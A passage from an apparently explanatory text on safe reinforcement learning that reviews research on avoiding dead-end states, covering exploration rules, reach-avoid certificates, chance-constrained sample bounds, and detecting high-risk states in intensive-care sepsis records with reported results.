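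A penalty can influence the learner only after the learner has seen a failure. The delivery robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of toppling on each climb, so it would climb the stairs about 1,000 times on average before it first toppled. Until then, the stairs would appear to always work and cost only 2, whatever the value of D.

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule meant to reduce the number of failures during exploration. If an action leads to a trap with probability at least λ, the learner may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. An action that is always fatal is forbidden, and one fatal 80 percent of the time is limited to 20 percent of visits to that state. But if an action is fatal half the time, the learner may still choose it on half of its visits, and would then enter the trap on a quarter of them.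 The learner also has to learn these probabilities by exploring, so the rule can't protect its first attempts.

Other methods look for a low-cost policy that reaches the goal with a required probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "certificate", a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. In the simplest version, a success after T steps counts as γ^T, where γ is a discount factor, and a failure counts as 0. The expected value is a valid lower bound, but it can be very low for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps gets a bound of 0.13.

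To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide by the average of γ^T over successful runs. This would give the exact probability in the simple version. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses a more complex version that gives the learner more frequent feedback, in which the result is only an estimate. RAPCPO also doesn't enforce the required probability at every stage of training, so the final policy isn't guaranteed to meet it.

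On two simulated tasks without randomness, RAPCPO's policies reached the goal more often than those of RC-PPO, an earlier method for deterministic problems, given the same amount of training. RAPCPO succeeded in 78 percent of runs on a navigation task and 89 percent on an aircraft task, compared with 62 and 74 percent for RC-PPO. On two simulated walking robots with random disturbances, RAPCPO's policies succeeded in 94 and 80 percent of runs, where 50 percent was required. On the first robot, raising the requirement to 80 percent or more greatly increased the cost but hardly improved the success rate.

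Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove a stronger guarantee for the final policy. The constraint limits the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget. The learner draws the same number of sample transitions for every action in every state. It then works backwards through states and remaining budgets, assuming at each step the worst transition probabilities consistent with the samples. With high probability, the resulting upper bounds on the risk hold for every policy at once, so the learner doesn't need new samples for each policy it considers. If no policy has an upper bound within the allowed risk, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

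If the learner wants a policy whose return is within ε of the best policy that meets the limit with a safety margin ρ, the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to

(number of states) × (number of actions) × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Halving the safety margin quadruples the second term. The guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns, not to the sampling, during which the learner has to try every fatal action many times. This requires a simulator that reproduces the traps correctly. With two doors, the learner would send a simulated robot through each.

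### Recognising traps from medical records

In medicine, experimenting with dangerous actions is unacceptable and simulators are often unreliable, but hospitals have records of past treatments. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to look for states in which a patient will die whatever the doctors do. It covers 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Every four hours, the doctors chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

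The method trains two neural networks. One estimates the probability of death after each treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The other estimates the probability of recovery under the same assumption. The second network would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but here it serves as a check on the first. A patient gets a red flag if the median estimate over all 25 treatments is at least 0.25 for death and at most 0.75 for recovery. This is a much weaker condition than P* = 0, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as proof of a trap.

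Two days before death, the method identified 2.7 percent of the patients who died as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. The test set contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so roughly eight flags were correct and five were false. Even with a very low false-positive rate, many of the flagged patients can survive. Flags that lasted were more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

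Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average outcome with conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. On records of 6,188 patients, their method raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average. They also measured how well each version distinguished patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

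| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.663 |
| With lower estimates for treatments that are rare in the data | 0.769 |
| With tail risk | 0.774 |
| With both changes | 0.791 |

The first change alone provides most of the improvement, and adding tail risk to it raises the score by only 0.022. This makes sense because there are only two final outcomes. If a treatment leads to death with probability 0.05, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, and if the probability is 0.10 or more, all of them are. With perfect estimates, tail risk would rank patients in the same order as the probability of death, except that it would not distinguish between patients whose probability is 0.10 or more. Any improvement in the score therefore has to come from better estimates. Some of the earlier warnings may also reflect a more sensitive alarm, since survivors got flags earlier too.

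Neither study can confirm that a flagged patient was in a trap, because each record shows only the treatments the patient received. A death doesn't prove that a different treatment would also have failed, and doctors may give the most aggressive treatments to patients already most likely to die. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments, and Fatemi and colleagues had not tested their method on data from another hospital.
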